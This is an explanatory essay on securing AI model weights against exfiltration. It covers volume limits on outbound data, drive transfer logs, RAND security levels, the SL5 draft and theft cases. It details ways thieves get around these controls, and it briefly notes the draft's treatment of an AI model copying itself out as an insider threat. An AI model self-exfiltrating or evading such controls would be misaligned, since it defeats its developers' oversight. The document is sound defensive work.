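Encryption that only the accelerator can undo would stop the malware in the first three rows. It would also stop an insider, unless they could get the key or make the system release the weights in readable form.

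The size argument holds for the first row, because a thief who has to hide a few hundred megabytes at a time on other people's drives will not get a frontier model out before it is obsolete. The second row is less certain. The theft needs a large drive that regularly enters and leaves the site, and an owner who doesn't question the 60 GB of missing space or the constantly blinking light. That is plausible in a lax organisation, but much less so at a site that issues its own drives and checks them.

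The planted courier is the more serious case for anyone relying on size to protect the weights, because he avoids most of the obstacles that size creates. He brings a big enough drive, can try to leave it connected until the copy is complete, and doesn't need the internet. He also gets around some controls aimed at insiders. Anthropic requires an employee who wants access to the weights to authenticate with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. A server that runs the model has standing permission to read the weights, so malware on that server would not need to make such a request. The rules on escorts and signed code therefore protect against this attack more than the approval system does.

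An insider who already has access doesn't need malware, so there is no malicious program to find. To stop such an insider, the SL5 draft relies on vetting, monitoring and a rule that two people must authorise any operation on the weights. It acknowledges that private companies may not be able to vet staff well enough without government help. The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leaves specific measures against that to later versions. On a properly isolated network, such a model would also need a person to carry the weights out.

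## What limits on outbound volume would protect

A model's size slows a thief only if something restricts how fast data can leave. Drives restrict this very little, since a fast one can copy all of Kimi K3 in under half an hour. But a defender can limit how much data leaves the site each day. With a limit of a few gigabytes, stealing a terabyte would take months, however much the thief's drive can hold.

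### Anthropic's limits on network traffic

The "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls that Anthropic announced in May 2025 apply this idea to networks. A transfer big enough to contain a model should stand out, so security systems can block it. Anthropic hopes the controls will eventually hold back even an attacker who has otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

Anthropic did not say how low the limits were. Most of the new protections it described follow established security practice, but it considered the limits more unusual and experimental. Setting them had already helped its staff detect and respond to problems, because the staff first had to work out what data were leaving its systems and by what route. Anyone who sets an allowance for drives would have to work out the same things.

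The security standard that includes these controls covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states' untargeted attacks. Anthropic excluded state programmes that target it specifically, for example by recruiting an insider, and roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Many of the groups behind air-gap malware would probably fall outside the standard too.

Anthropic also wrote that it may "eventually" have to keep weights and other key assets on air-gapped networks, and that the bandwidth controls help it prepare. Drives would then become the main way to take those assets out.

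Other developers have said less about volume. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had moved some of its technology onto offline systems and blocked outside connections unless someone explicitly approved them, but it gave no limit in bytes. Security staff from both companies later contributed to the SL5 draft, though Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

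### RAND's five security levels

The "SL5" in that draft's name comes from RAND's 2024 report, which defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists measures that affect copying, drives or volume.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that affect copying, drives or volume |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of access to the weights |
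| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage; access through software that makes copying harder; regular sweeps for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on output rate, enforced in hardware; no devices near the machines that store weights |
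| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; rigorous device inspections; nobody can carry out large amounts of data |

RAND's scheme includes limits on volume at the fourth level, while Anthropic adopted a first version for a standard aimed at weaker attackers. At SL5, RAND wants transfer rules strict enough that even people with approved access could not take large amounts of data "out of the room". That wording covers carrying out a drive in a pocket as well as sending data over a cable. RAND does not specify in its summary how many bytes count as large.

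Some of the experts RAND consulted thought rate limits were an incredibly useful way to prevent theft, with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to that work. Both groups could be right about different sites, because a limit disrupts work more at a site that needs to send out more data.

### How much has to fit under a cap

The SL5 draft sides with the first camp. Thiergart and colleagues want the hardware cap on a weight enclave to keep the weights in even if nobody notices an attempt to steal them. This works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where it isn't, the draft calls for other controls. It leaves the thresholds as an open question.

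Outbound data would have to be capped at about 49 KB per second for Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights to take a year to send out. At four bytes per token, that cap allows about 12,000 tokens of text per second, which is ample for a small research group.

Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 AI agents outside the enclave and each receives 50 tokens per second from the model. Their traffic totals 2 MB per second. A thief who used all of that capacity would have the model in nine days. If nine tenths of the tokens were the model's private reasoning, and the enclave removed them before sending the answers, the cap could be a tenth as high and the theft would take 90 days.

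The draft describes other ways to reduce the traffic. A laboratory can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, so their data never cross the boundary. It can also have the most capable model send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside then carries out.

A cap on data sent over the cable does not limit what leaves on drives, though. For the encrypted media that carry larger transfers, the draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" but sets no volume limit. Its designers are also unsure whether long-distance encrypted lines could ever be safe enough to replace those shipments.

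### Applying the limit to drives

A site can start by disabling most of its drive ports and sending all outbound files through a few supervised transfer stations, which count the bytes written to each device and by each person in each period. A limit per device stops a drive meant for one log file from leaving with a terabyte on it, and a limit per person stops someone from spreading a model over ten drives. Fifty people could still take out 500 GB a day at 10 GB each, so the site also needs a limit on the total.

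Software that counts outbound data can fail, or an attacker can tamper with it. Small media limit volume without relying on software. A single-layer Blu-ray disc holds 25 GB and a DVD 4.7 GB, so Kimi K3 would fill 63 Blu-ray discs or 332 DVDs, and a guard can count discs. If the discs are write-once, nobody can erase and refill them, and the site can keep a duplicate of each one to check later what left. Replacing memory sticks with write-once discs also prevents the reuse of a single stick, which Flame relied on.

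A site can bring in data almost entirely without drives by using a one-way device, often called a data diode. A typical one has a light source on the outside, a light detector on the inside, and an optical fibre between them. The inside has no light source, so it can't send data back. This also means the receiver can't request a damaged file again, so the sender has to repeat data or add error-correcting information. At 10 gigabits per second, the 28 TB of training text in the earlier example would arrive in a little over six hours, and no supposedly empty drives would go back out. Malware can still come in through the device, but it can't send data out by the same route.

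Small exports such as logs can also go out over a deliberately slow line. A serial cable running at 115,200 bits per second carries about 1 GB a day, so a thief using its full capacity would need more than four years to send out Kimi K3's weights.

The site's legitimate large exports, mainly finished models, need a separate path, with drives that the site issues and numbers, a named recipient and a key that travels separately. If these exports shared the everyday allowance, that allowance would have to be large enough for a model, and everyone who sends out logs could export that much data too.

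### How long a leak would take

A simple formula gives the protection that an allowance provides:

days to leak = effective size ÷ (daily outbound allowance × share a thief could use unnoticed)

Kimi K3's effective size is 1.56 TB as published, and perhaps 0.4 TB if heavy compression works on a model that large. The figures in the table apply if a thief can use 10 per cent of the allowance without anyone noticing.

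| Daily allowance | Thief's share | Days for 1.56 TB | Days for 0.4 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 1 GB | 1,560 | 400 |
| 100 GB | 10 GB | 156 | 40 |
| 2 TB | 200 GB | 8 | 2 |

The model is the same in every row, but the protection ranges from two days to more than four years, depending on how much data the site routinely sends out. The size of the weights protects a site well if its allowance is 10 GB a day, but hardly at all if it sends out 2 TB a day because it exports models or exchanges gradients with other sites.

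The same formula can give the largest daily allowance that would delay a thief for a chosen time. To make the theft take a year, the site could allow 43 GB of outbound data a day if it assumed the thief would move the weights at their published size, or 11 GB a day if it assumed the thief would compress them first.

Delaying a theft helps only if someone is likely to notice it before it is complete, or if the model will have lost its value by then. Suppose the chance of detection is 1 per cent a day. A thief who needs 400 days has less than a 2 per cent chance of finishing undetected, while one who needs eight days has a 92 per cent chance. Without monitoring, a low limit still slows the theft, but a patient spy may be willing to wait.

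The 10 per cent figure is the weakest number in the formula because it is an assumption. If a site allows 10 GB a day but normally sends 2 GB, a thief might use the other 8 GB unnoticed because the total stays within the limit. Sending the 1.56 TB would then take 195 days instead of 1,560. Allowances should therefore closely match actual need, and encrypted or compressed exports deserve extra suspicion because a reviewer can't see what is in them.

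A site can also measure the share by staging thefts of its own data. RAND includes automated and manual attempts to get the weights out at SL4. The SL5 draft bases its bandwidth cap on a NIST control that calls for regular exfiltration tests. Testers could hide dummy data among real exports, increase the amount until someone objected, and put the result into the formula.

The formula also shows the value of a separate path for model exports. Take a site that sends out 10 GB of logs a day and one 1.56 TB model a month. If both share a monthly allowance of 1.86 TB, a thief using 10 per cent of it could copy the model out in a little over eight months. If the paths are separate, stealing it through the logs at the same rate of 10 per cent would take more than four years. A percentage limit gives little protection on the model path, because one extra drive can hold the whole model. Staff there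 have to check the number of drives, the model and the recipient for each shipment.

### Ways around a limit

Compression reduces the first number in the formula, so the defender can plan for the smallest copy that might work. Planning for 0.4 TB instead of 1.56 TB means allowing about a quarter as much data out for the same delay. If anyone showed that a model the size of Kimi K3 still worked when stored at 0.1 bits per parameter, its weights would shrink to 35 GB, and even the 10 GB allowance would give a delay of only 35 days. The defender therefore needs to review the limit whenever compression research advances.

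Several carriers working together can defeat limits on individuals. If each person may move 10 GB a day and there is no overall limit, ten accomplices could move Kimi K3 in 16 days. An overall limit is the main defense, because it stays the same however many people take part. Collusion also weakens any rule that requires two people to approve a transfer. The NIST guidance quoted in the SL5 draft suggests rotating those duties so that the same two people do not always approve each other's requests.

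Exceptions are harder to deal with, because the people who grant them usually have good reasons. For example, when a cluster fails, a manager might approve a large drive for the afternoon because a specialist needs diagnostic files that exceed the allowance. One 2 TB drive a year adds only 5.5 GB a day to the average, but a thief who gets access to it can take the whole model at once. Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls among the work it still had to do in 2025. At SL5, RAND would forbid staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. Few companies would accept that rule for a system that earns money, which may explain why the experts disagreed most about measures that reduce productivity.

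A thief can also use a device that never goes through a transfer station and so isn't counted. Memory cards hold up to 2 TB and are small enough to hide almost anywhere, and a technician may leave with a supposedly failed disk that still works. RAND's sweeps, bans and inspections address hidden devices, and a site can destroy old disks on the premises instead of returning them to the supplier.

Copies elsewhere are a bigger gap. A limit protects only the copies behind it, so the 10 GB allowance at the cluster would not stop someone from stealing a laptop that holds the model. According to the talk *Security*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected them increasingly to restrict weights to data centres. RAND already rules out such copies at SL2.

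### Small files

Volume limits do very little to protect anything small. At the thief's 1 GB a day, a hypothetical 100 MB of source code could be copied out in under two and a half hours, and a 420 MB fine-tuning add-on in about ten. Passwords and encryption keys are so small that no workable limit could protect them.

A serious theft of AI secrets can involve very little data, as the case of former Google engineer Linwei Ding shows. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the systems that let thousands of chips work together. He had first copied the information into a notes application on his work laptop and converted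 the notes to PDF files, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection.

Prosecutors in Harold Martin's case used a rate of 10,000 pages per gigabyte. At that rate, Ding's 2,000 pages come to about 200 MB, or roughly 0.6 MB a day over eleven months. He used a network, but the pages would also have fitted on a single CD. A limit high enough to let a site export its ordinary logs would not have stopped him.

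Competitors also want the know-how behind AI progress, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out generally doesn't exist as a single digital object that a developer can isolate. They identify 44 ways it could be stolen and propose a separate set of five security levels for it. Because such insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise, RAND considers them "far harder to contain" than weights.

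A model's answers are another small target. The SL5 draft lists outputs among the assets to protect because a rival could use them to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. A billion tokens of answers take up about 4 GB, which would take four days to send at the thief's share of the outbound volume. The imitation would probably be worse than the original but might be good enough for some purposes. The stolen data would also look like the system's ordinary output.

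Stealing a small secret can also weaken the protection of a large one. A stolen encryption key does not by itself move the weights, so a thief who has it still faces the volume limit. An administrator's password may be more useful to him, because he might use it to raise the daily allowance or reset the count. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software to enforce the critical rules and wants hardware to do it. A single-layer disc, for example, holds no more than 25 GB even if a thief uses a stolen password to change the transfer station's settings.

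## What transfer logs would have to record

A daily or monthly transfer limit works only if someone tracks how much data has already left. A transfer log does this by recording who wrote what to which device, when, and with whose approval. Without a log, a guard can stop one enormous export but can't tell that a technician has taken 9 GB on each of the past 30 days.

Those 30 exports would all fit under a 10 GB daily limit. But if the technician's job produces only 200 MB of diagnostic files a week, the month's total of 270 GB is about 300 times what the job needs, and a reviewer with a log could see that at once. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2025) mentions that unusual patterns in logs may reveal attempts to smuggle data out of secret systems.

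After a theft, investigators need the transfer log to work out what was taken. The CIA monitored its hacking network so little that its highest estimate of how much data Joshua Schulte stole was nearly 190 times its lowest.

### The fields

Official guidance on logs covers who, when and where, but tends to leave out how much data was transferred. NIST's 2025 guidance on portable storage suggests recording the system, user, device serial number, date and time. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, a page from the American programme that approves cloud services for government use, repeats NIST's general rule that such records should establish what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who was involved. An entry could satisfy both lists and look the same whether 40 MB or 4 TB had been copied. NIST lets each organisation add fields, and a site guarding model weights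 should first add the number of bytes transferred.

| Field | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|
| Device's serial number and capacity | Ties the transfer to one object and sets the most it could be carrying |
| Bytes written | Counts towards the limits per device, per person and for the whole site |
| Hash of each file | Lets a reviewer check that the file that left is the one somebody approved |
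| Source | Distinguishes a server that holds logs from one that holds weights |
| Operator | Adds up one person's exports across many devices |
| Approver | Shows who else knew of the export, and whether the same two people always approve each other |
| Time out and time back | Shows how long a drive was outside and which drives never returned |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single byte of the file produces a completely different hash, so the site can confirm that nobody altered an approved file. For the same reason, a list of the hashes of forbidden files gives little protection, since a thief can change one byte of a weight file so that it no longer matches the list. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes of all 118 files in a copy of Kimi K3 would take up less than 4 KB.

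Serial numbers don't always identify a drive, because some cheap drives don't have one and someone with the right tools can make a drive report any number. The site can issue its own drives with numbered, tamper-evident labels. NIST's portable-storage guidance recommends using only labelled drives that the organisation owns. The labels may state who can use each drive, on which system and for what purpose.

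NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) covers the time a drive spends outside. It describes a library where staff check drives out and return them, and calls for organisations to document each journey. An optional addition calls for a named custodian at every stage. SP 800-53 also calls for evidence that a person can't later deny, such as a digital signature on an approval. If the approver signs with a key that the operator doesn't have, the operator can't add the approval afterwards.

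### Why an infected computer cannot keep its own log

The computer that writes to the drive can log each transfer, because its operating system already handles every file. But malware that controls the computer can delete log entries or write to the drive without creating any. An administrator can do much the same, as Schulte did.

NIST's catalogue recommends storing the records on a physically different system, so that whoever breaks into the computer doesn't also get its log. Other options are to use a different operating system for the log, write it to discs that can't be erased, or require two people to approve any deletion. These measures protect existing entries, but an infected computer can still send false ones, so transfers have to be measured outside that computer.

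One solution is for the transfer stations that enforce the volume limits to measure the transfers too. The isolated computer sends files to a station over an internal link, and the station writes them to the drive, so malware on the isolated computer has no direct access to the drive. The malware can still add stolen data to a file due for export, and the station will count that data but may not recognise it. The station is also exposed to infection because it handles drives from outside, so it should run as little software as possible and clean each drive before use. According to SecurityBrief UK, ESET advises that cleaning drives before they enter an isolated system could disrupt many of the techniques in its survey.

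A simpler option is a counter outside the host, the computer that the drive plugs into. It would sit in the cable and add up the amount of data in each write command. Because the counter wouldn't accept instructions from the host, malware there couldn't change the count, but the count wouldn't show what the data were. Forensic investigators already put a similar device, called a write blocker, between a computer and a drive to prevent all writing.

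Staff can also check a returned drive for changes since they issued it. This can uncover malware, but a thief may already have copied the stolen files elsewhere and erased them from the drive. Checking the drive before it leaves is more useful for stopping a theft.

### Hidden space on an approved drive

Suppose an approved 64 GB stick is meant to carry 2 GB of logs, and malware on the isolated computer puts another 500 MB in a hidden partition, as ProjectSauron did. The checks would give different results:

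| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| File log on the infected computer | 2 GB, as approved |
| Counter in the cable | About 2.5 GB |
| List of files on the stick | 2 GB, nothing odd |
| Comparison of the whole stick with its original state | The visible partition is 500 MB smaller, with unexplained data beyond its end |
| Transfer station | No hidden partition, unless the station itself is infected |

The entry on theft over USB in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue lists ProjectSauron's malware as Remsec. It also describes Agent.btz, which stored information about the infected computer in a file called thumb.dd on every USB stick connected to it. A list of files should reveal thumb.dd, but not a partition that Windows doesn't recognise.

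MITRE suggests that defenders look for a newly connected USB device followed by high-volume copying or access to sensitive files. It gives no threshold for high volume, and 500 MB might not qualify. This monitoring usually runs on the host, so malware with full control of the host could interfere with it. MITRE also recommends data-loss-prevention software, which can block sensitive files from being copied to a drive but may not recognise weights that the thief has encrypted.

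The counter is also less useful for large exports, because every drive writes some extra data for its own bookkeeping and the site has to tolerate a small mismatch. If the site allows 1 per cent, a 2 GB export may exceed its approved size by 20 MB, so the hidden 500 MB stands out. A 1 TB export may exceed it by 10 GB, enough for 20 such partitions. A site that exports little can therefore check its drives much more strictly.

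Wiping drives between journeys helps, and NIST recommends reformatting them before use on different equipment. But a quick format of the visible partition leaves a hidden one intact, so staff have to clear the whole drive. Even that may leave data behind, as NIST's catalogue lists USB sticks and solid-state drives as hard to wipe because they don't all support the necessary commands in a standard way.

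### When 40 GB becomes 440 GB

Suppose an approver signs for 40 GB of diagnostic files, and the station's counter then shows 440 GB written to the drive. The difference is

440 GB − 40 GB = 400 GB

which is about a quarter of Kimi K3 as published, or all of it if heavy compression worked. Staff should hold the drive until somebody can explain the difference.

The 400 GB gap shows that the drive received far more data than the approval allowed. The drive may not hold 400 GB of extra data, though, because the counter includes writes that replace earlier ones. If a 40 GB copy failed near the end ten times before succeeding, the counter would show about 440 GB. Overwriting 400 GB of the drive to clean it before the copy would produce the same total. The approver may also have typed 40 instead of 440.

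The other fields narrow down the possibilities. A 64 GB drive can hold at most 24 GB of unapproved data, whatever the counter shows, while a 1 TB drive could hold all 400 GB.

If the drive is still in the building, staff can compare its contents with the approved hashes. Finding only the approved 40 GB supports the innocent explanations, while finding another 400 GB of random-looking data is a reason to treat the case as a theft. If the drive has gone, the log gives only its serial number, an operator's name and an upper limit on how much data it carried. Somebody else may have used that operator's login. NIST suggests checking such records against physical access records, which would show whether the operator was in the building at the time.

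Someone could still steal weights even if both figures in the log are 40 GB. They could put the weights into the diagnostic files before the approver signs, and the hashes would match because the approved files already contained the weights. The approver would have to look inside the files to notice.

### Reviewing afterwards or blocking during the write

At 1 GB/s, copying Kimi K3 takes 26 minutes. A weekly log review would come three and a half days later on average, by which time the drive could be in another country. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) requires organisations to check part of their transfer logs at least once a month, or all of them for secret and top secret systems. NIST lets each organisation choose the interval.

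Monthly reviews work better against slow thefts. A thief who moves 60 GB a week needs 26 trips to carry out Kimi K3, so a monthly reviewer has about five chances to notice before the final trip.

A control meant to stop a fast copy has to act while the copy is running. NIST's portable-storage guidance recommends alerts when someone plugs in a device or transfers data, but a guard who takes five minutes to reach the station could arrive after 300 GB has been copied. The station should instead stop the copy automatically when it reaches the approved size plus a small margin. With a margin of 1 per cent, the 40 GB export would have stopped at 40.4 GB. The site gets a second chance to catch an oversized copy if nobody may take a drive out until a person has compared the amount written with the amount approved.

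The station should also block writes when it can't keep its log. NIST's catalogue has an optional control that shuts a system down if logging fails, though NIST recognises that a partial shutdown may be more practical when an organisation depends on the system. Shutting down a transfer station stops only exports, so it disrupts the site less than shutting down the cluster.

### Two-person approval

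Anthropic's two-person approval process for access to model weights generates several of the fields the log would need, including who requested access, why, who approved it and when the permission expired. Anthropic expects the process to reduce the chance that a single compromised account exposes the weights. When fewer people have access at any moment, there is also less activity to monitor.

A site would need to log which device was used, how many bytes were transferred and when the device was returned, because permission to read the weights doesn't show where they went next. It would also need to approve the export separately. Otherwise, an employee with a good reason to open the weights for an hour could use that time to copy them.

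Anthropic also collects its security logs centrally, analyses them automatically and uses decoys to detect intruders. A decoy might work well at a transfer station. If the cluster held a fake weights file that no legitimate job used, any attempt to export it would be a strong sign of theft.

### How well such controls work, and what they cost

Neither NIST nor MITRE reports how often these measures catch a thief. The best public evidence is an audit of whether the NSA put its own controls in place. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA planned 40 security measures under the name Secure the Net. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) covers seven of them.

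Government Executive (2017) reports that the auditors found the NSA had implemented four, including two-person access to data centres and machine rooms. The agency had not fully installed technology to oversee privileged users. It also had not effectively reduced the number of those users or of "data transfer agents", whom SC Magazine's *DoD faults NSA for lax security implementations* defines as the people authorised to use removable media. Federal Times adds that the agency couldn't give an exact number of people able to transfer data and had left racks of highly classified servers unlocked.

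The audit was issued inside the government on 29 August 2016, two days after the FBI arrested Harold Martin, who had decades of stolen material at home. It shows that three years after Snowden's leaks, one of the world's best-resourced security agencies still had trouble listing who was allowed to operate a drive. It doesn't show how well a complete set of controls would have worked.

FedRAMP's rules suggest that the stronger measures are expensive or inconvenient. All three of its service classes must meet NIST's general rule on what a record contains. Only the strictest class must store logs on a separate system or compare them with physical access records, and no class has to require two people to approve deleting a log. FedRAMP's *Media Protection (MP)* doesn't require any class to have a named custodian for drives in transit.

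The staff time and number of false alarms depend on how much a site exports. Take a hypothetical site with 50 exports a day, five minutes of an approver's time for each, and innocent mismatches in 2 per cent of them. Approval would take just over four hours a day, and there would be one false alarm every day. If a real theft happened once a year, its alarm would be one of about 250 over the year's working days, and staff used to false alarms might dismiss it. For a large export, reading back 1.56 TB at 1 GB/s to check the hashes would add 26 minutes.

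Anthropic reports that 5.2 per cent of its employees work in security and related roles, but those roles cover far more than transfer logs.

### Tracing a stolen copy

If the other controls fail and a stolen model turns up, a hidden mark in the weights may help trace it. Brown and colleagues embedded 128 bits in a single layer of a model, enough to encode the time and the data centre or server the copy came from. They spread the mark over randomly chosen weights and designed it so that ordinary training would disturb it as little as possible. Calculating the mark took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip, once the weights and data were loaded.

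They then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3 per cent of the mark's raw bits were wrong afterwards, and an error-correcting code recovered all 128 bits of the message. But they did not test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose. They also used a billion tokens to repair a compressed model, far more than in this fine-tuning, so a mark that survives ordinary fine-tuning may not survive compression and repair.

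If the site put a different mark in every authorised copy of the weights and recorded it beside the drive's serial number, investigators could trace a recovered copy to one entry in the transfer log. Adding a mark changes the file, so the log would need the hash of the marked version. Malware that copied the weights straight from a server would take the server's own mark, which would identify the place and perhaps the time, but not the person who carried the drive.

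The developer also needs a copy of the stolen weights to read the mark. It could get one if a criminal sells or publishes them, but it may never get one if a state runs the model in secret.
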